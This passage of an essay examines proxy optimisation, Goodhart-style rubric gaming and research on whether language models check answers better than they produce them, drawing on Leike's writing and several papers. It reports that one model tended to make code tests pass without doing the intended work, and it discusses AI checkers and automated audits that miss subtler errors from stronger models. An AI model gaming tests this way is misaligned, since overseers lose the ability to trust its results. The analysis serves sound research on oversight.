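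But the rubric covers a different question from the original, since it leaves out whether the refrigerator door bumps into the kitchen table. That may not matter much if the manufacturer has never seen the rubric, because a company that makes quiet, efficient refrigerators probably takes care over the rest as well. The correlation between the score and overall quality weakens once the manufacturer, or an AI system in training, works to raise the score.

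Suppose a manufacturer has £100 per refrigerator to split between making it quiet, which the rubric measures, and making its hinges last, which the rubric doesn't measure. Let the benefit of each be the square root of the amount spent on it, so each extra pound helps less than the last.

| Spent on quietness | Spent on hinges | Score for quietness | Total benefit to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| £16 | £84 | 4.0 | 13.2 |
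| £50 | £50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| £84 | £16 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| £100 | £0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The score rises with every row of the table, but the buyer's benefit peaks at an even split and then falls. This fits Leike's view in 2022 that developers can usefully optimise a proxy for a while, but that any proxy for good alignment research eventually yields work that looks compelling and is fundamentally flawed. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the rubric doesn't measure the buyer's benefit.

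The same thing happens with tests for code, another kind of manufactured predicate. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, writes that the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases", meaning it tended to make tests pass without doing the intended work. He also reports that later models behave much better and that simple changes to training data had large effects. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test and another judges the transcript. He calls it very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available. The audit is also a manufactured predicate, so a better score is informative only to the extent that the judging model's verdicts match what people mean by "aligned".

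### Hard fuzzy tasks

Tasks with no crisp predicate have also been an obstacle in Leike's own field. *Alignment is not solved* says that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though its research on supervising AI had focused on them for much of 2025. The team didn't know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for (verdicts researchers can treat as correct) don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning made no difference.

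Leike considers automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task, but he doesn't think this necessarily prevents its automation. He wants to make progress measurable wherever possible. For some kinds of alignment research, the field uses a score called "performance gap recovered" (PGR). Suppose a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and a strong model reaches 90% when trained on correct labels but 81% when trained by the weak supervisor. The supervisor has then recovered 70% of the gap. PGR works well as a target for automated research, but calculating it requires knowing the correct labels. In other areas, Leike suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and refining it until it is hard enough to exploit that the AIs doing the research produce something interesting.

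Once people notice that the hinges break, they can add them to the rubric. This depends on people being able to see what is wrong with the outputs, which Leike thinks they can still do for an AI researcher of roughly human ability. He doubts that it will work for much more capable systems. Once people can't understand what a model is doing, he writes, improving it would feel like trying to raise its score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust.

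The remaining difficulty may be research taste, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. Leike proposes to compensate for poor taste by letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and having models replicate the most interesting results many times. A commenter on his post objected that copies of the same model, or closely related models, tend to make the same errors. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes. The commenter also argued that no one could audit fuzzy judgement as a separate stage, because a model writing research code constantly decides what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report.

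The objection is strongest against replication, which can show that a result recurs but not that the experiment measured the right thing. Leike would probably reply that decisions based on taste take up very little of his team's research time, so automating the engineering alone would be a large gain. That is plausible as an estimate of hours saved. But a researcher can choose what to measure in five minutes, and if she chooses badly, three months of flawless automated engineering will answer the wrong question.

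## What experiments on language models show

Leike's proposal to have models filter and replicate research findings works only if models judge answers well. Researchers can measure this on tasks with known answers. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a system checks answers and how well it produces them. P ≠ NP doesn't imply that a system will be better at checking, though some people assume it does.

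### From complexity classes to trained models

A complexity class describes what the best possible algorithm can do, whereas a language model runs whatever procedure it learned in training, which may be much worse. Suppose a model checks each clause of a 3-SAT formula correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. A hard random formula with 300 variables has about 1,281 clauses, so the model has a 28% chance of checking them all without a mistake. The same model might solve the formula correctly by passing it to a SAT solver, and neither outcome would contradict P ≠ NP.

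Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, make the inference explicitly. Their method gives a model a suggested answer, often an arbitrary one, and asks the model to check it before solving the problem. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A hasty solver says the ball costs 10 cents. If the prompt suggests that the ball costs $1, the model works out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. It has now written down both conditions and is more likely to find the right answer, 5 cents.

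Their explanation of why this helps assumes that checking a candidate answer is easier for models than producing the correct one. The only support they give at that point is a remark in brackets that most people agree that P ≠ NP and that language models are "aligned with majority people". A model trained on what people write may well repeat their opinion about P versus NP, but that has no bearing on how well it checks a sum.

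The method seems to work. Wu and Yao tested eight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose in every comparison, by 4 to 13 percentage points on school maths problems and by 1 to 5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models also wrote 22–46% more text, which may explain part of the gain. But higher accuracy does not show that the models are better at checking answers than at producing them.

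In a more relevant experiment, reported in an appendix, Wu and Yao replaced the arbitrary suggestion with the true answer, without telling the model that it was true, and accuracy rose significantly. They conclude that checking is easier than producing, though they acknowledge that a true answer can give the model extra information. This limitation is serious because a model can score higher just by copying. A model that solves 60% of problems by itself and adopts the suggestion in half of the remaining cases would score 80% with true suggestions, without checking anything. To distinguish checking from copying, we need to know how often the model also accepts tempting wrong answers. Wu and Yao did try false options on GPQA-Diamond, but they measured the model's final answers, not its verdicts on the suggestions.

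The paper also describes cases where its assumption fails because the model doesn't notice that a suggestion violates one of the problem's conditions. In other cases the model checks the suggestion correctly but still gets the problem wrong. For example, a model correctly rejected the suggestion "1" in a problem about three-egg omelettes, but then counted the three eggs twice and answered 21 dozen instead of 7.

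Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) overstate the mathematics in *The Future of Facts*. They distinguish several kinds of gap and trace one, the computational gap, to P versus NP. They add that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. Nobody has proved this in the sense that matters for P versus NP, since doing so would prove that P ≠ NP. Their experiments concern a different kind of gap, so they don't depend on this claim.

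### Models that check their own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, noticed that people who were optimistic about self-correcting models often relied on the argument from complexity. They doubted that the argument applied to language models, which they thought may work more by approximate retrieval than by reasoning. To test this, they had GPT-4 solve problems, check its own solutions and try again when it found an error, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced GPT-4's checks with those of a program that never errs.

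One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Another was to colour the points of a small network so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same task with unfamiliar words. The table gives the share of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved under each arrangement, and its error rates when checking a larger set of proposed solutions. The program in the third column told GPT-4 only whether its answer was right.

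| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as checker | Solved with a program as checker | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Graph colouring is NP-complete, and checking a colouring takes a single loop in Python. Yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often because of links that were not in the network, so its checks were badly incomplete in the sense used for NP. It judged 72.4% of all proposed colourings correctly, while a checker that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%.

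GPT-4 checked answers much better in the Game of 24, but its self-checks still didn't help because it rarely found a correct answer. At the error rates in the table, if five of 100 proposals were correct, it would accept about four correct ones and ten of the 95 wrong ones.

The program helped mainly because its verdicts were correct. Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times without feedback, stopping when the program accepted an answer. This solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the colouring problems. Both figures were higher than those for 15 rounds with detailed criticism.

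In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models newer than GPT-4 on much harder work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake.

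GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked steps far better than chance. The published averages imply that each accepted at least 78% of the correct steps and rejected at least 78% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all correct steps but caught only about 44% of the wrong ones, and the older GPT-4.1 caught about 14%. These weaker checkers failed at soundness because they accepted too many wrong steps, which is the opposite of GPT-4's fault in graph colouring.

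Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models'. GPT-5 too caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors were probably harder for other models to spot, not just for Gemini.

### Comparing the two scores

Pandit and colleagues also compared, for each solution, the share of steps the model got right with the share it correctly judged when checking the solution afterwards. The second share was higher for all but a few problems, and they concluded that checking a solution tends to be easier than generating it.

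But a checker needs little skill to outscore the solver. Suppose three of the solver's ten steps are correct. A checker that accepts every step judges three correctly, which equals the solver's score. One that tosses a coin averages five, and one that rejects every step gets seven. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on correct and wrong steps do show real ability, but comparing checker and solver scores exaggerates their advantage at checking.

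The share of correct steps also overstates how well a model solves problems, because a proof with one wrong step fails. Over half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, scored producing answers and checking them on the same scale. A model wrote several answers to a question and then picked one as the best. The score for producing was the score of a randomly chosen answer, and the score for checking was the score of the answer the model picked. A model that picked at random would get the same average score for both.

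Researchers ran 56 experiments on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, with models that included LLaMA-3 and GPT-4 Turbo. In 54 of them, the models were not significantly better at choosing among their own answers than at producing answers. On trivia questions, LLaMA-2 70B scored 53.2% when producing answers and 56.4% when choosing among them, but LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. These results are good evidence that the models gained little from choosing among their own answers, but weaker evidence that they couldn't check them, because choosing makes no difference when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

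None of these scores measures computing time, the quantity that defines NP. A model may check more accurately only because it works longer. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its balanced F1 score, which combines the share of correct steps accepted with the share of wrong steps caught, rose from 61 to 75. In a similar test with the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts was hardly better than a single quick verdict. A fair claim that checking takes less computation would have to count the extra work.

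### Stronger producers make subtler mistakes

How well a model checks solutions also depends on which model made the mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite factoring as a task that is easier to check than to do, but they measured how well models check instead of assuming it. Fifteen models attempted 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, then judged one another's solutions without seeing the answer key. The models were GPT-4o and Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models of various sizes.

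Checkers rejected correct solutions more often as problems got harder, partly because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39% of the wrong rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. A model that checks this way redoes the producer's work, as the judge does in Kosoy's second proof system, so it loses the advantage a certificate is supposed to give.

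Checkers caught wrong solutions more often when weaker models had written them, while the difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models' wrong solutions often contained obvious faults, such as contradictions. Stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through consistently, which made the result look sound.

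Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct solutions. If a weak model is right half the time and the checker catches 68% of its errors, 75% of the accepted solutions are correct. If a stronger model is right 80% of the time and the checker catches 17% of its errors, 82% of the accepted solutions are correct. The user still gets better answers from the stronger model, but the checker raises the share of correct answers by only 2 percentage points, compared with 25 for the weak model.

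Zhou and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B on 181 fairly easy maths problems. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. The weaker model gained more because its errors were easier to catch.

Using a better checker does not always make checking reliable. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at checking, almost in proportion. On hard maths problems, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and on hard language-reasoning problems the checkers did worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues also found in tests of reasoning models that checkers miss a larger share of the errors when the model producing the answers is stronger. Anyone who plans to use the same checker on increasingly capable systems should therefore expect it to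 miss a growing share of their errors, even if it does well today.

### Learning to check without learning to produce

Training can also make a model much better at checking answers than at finding them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it from point to point.

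Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of proposed trips through a network, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. They scored each trip by how much more probable it was under the trained model than under the original one. On networks outside the training data, the correct trip got the higher score in 99.3% of pairs. But the model failed to generate any Hamiltonian cycles, even for networks in the training data.

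They also prove that, in general, a model's scores can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the model almost never produces a right one. Suppose the original model produces a correct answer with probability 10⁻³⁰, and training makes every correct answer 20 times more probable while hardly changing the probability of wrong ones. The scores depend only on the change in probability, so they now separate right from wrong perfectly, but the chance of producing a correct answer is still only 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

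The proof doesn't use P ≠ NP and applies equally to tasks that an ordinary program can solve quickly. Razin and colleagues say that their task has a gap unless P = NP, but P ≠ NP cannot explain why the model produced no cycles. P ≠ NP concerns networks of unlimited size, while a prompt has room only for fairly small ones. The training also rewarded the model for ranking trips, not for writing them. The 99.3% measures picking the better of two answers, which is easier than judging one answer by itself.

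Graph colouring and the Hamiltonian cycle problem are both NP-complete, and a few lines of code can check a proposed solution to either. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than a program that rejects everything, but Pythia-1B, a far less capable model overall, became very good at telling Hamiltonian cycles from other routes because Razin and colleagues had trained it to do so.

### Recognising facts

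Language models can be better at checking answers than at producing them, even when finding the answer requires no search. A program with a table of capitals can answer "What is the capital of France?" as easily as it can check whether the answer is Paris, so P versus NP has no bearing on such questions. But a language model may recognise a fact that it can't recall, as people often do with names.

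Davidson and colleagues studied when this happens by teaching models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences about each of 150 facts and trained eight open models on these sentences. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. With more training the gap usually closed, although Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, still had a gap at the end.

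The gap opened again when the models later learned unrelated facts, because their ability to state the old facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them. When the new training instead changed an answer, for instance by naming a different cure, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A judge who relied on such a model could get a confident "yes" to two contradictory claims.

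Davidson and colleagues then tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise facts that the web rarely mentions, such as many old lottery numbers. They could do both for well-covered facts, such as recent closing prices of the S&P 500 share index. The two abilities differed for facts with moderate coverage. More reasoning had little effect on either ability, which makes sense if the models are limited by what they have stored.

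For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. The 34-point gap between 84% and 50% exaggerates how much better it is at checking, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never when the task is to give the score. If GPT 5.4 could check only by recalling the score, it would accept the right score half the time and reject nearly all wrong ones, for an average of about 75%. Its 84% therefore suggests that it recognises some scores it cannot produce.

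The size of the gap also depends on which wrong answers the experimenter chooses. When Davidson and colleagues asked about the weekly Billboard song chart, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Similarly, "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London".

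### What the gap tracks

In these experiments, the gap between generating and checking did not correspond to the problem's complexity class. GPT-4 did badly at checking answers to one NP-complete problem, Pythia-1B did well on another, and GPT 5.4 had an advantage at checking basketball scores, which involve no search. The results depended much more on what the model had learned, how convincing the wrong answers were and whether the check required the model to solve the problem again.

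The generation–verification gap can also change while the task stays the same. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models answered maths problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer was used to guide further training. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the average gap shrank by 26–40%. A smaller gap can be a good sign, because it may mean that the models have become better at producing answers. To decide whether to trust a checker, a judge should look at how often it accepts wrong answers rather than at the size of the gap.

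### Tasks without an answer key

All of these measurements require someone to know which answers are correct. Stechly and colleagues chose tasks that a program could check, and excluded creative writing because it has no formal standard of correctness. Zhou and colleagues compared final answers with a key, and expect their findings to hold wherever people can reliably define and check correctness. This requirement excludes many of the tasks that people would most like an AI to judge.

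The contest proofs come closest to such tasks, and judging them took people a long time. Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of human work, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write a solution. The annotators also had official solutions to consult, which nobody has for an open research problem.

Even with such problems, a model can miss what an expert notices. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but had shown it only for a single value. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model that did fairly well as a checker, accepted the step, but a human annotator rejected it. Pandit and colleagues could count the acceptance as an error because they had the annotator's verdict. A user who has only the checker's verdict has no sign that anything is wrong.

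She can test the checker on contest problems first, but the result may not carry over to her own problem. The producer may be stronger, its mistakes may be subtler, and the checker may be less familiar with the subject. Each of these differences made checking worse in at least one of the experiments. If she is judging a research plan, there may be no agreed standard for counting the checker's errors.
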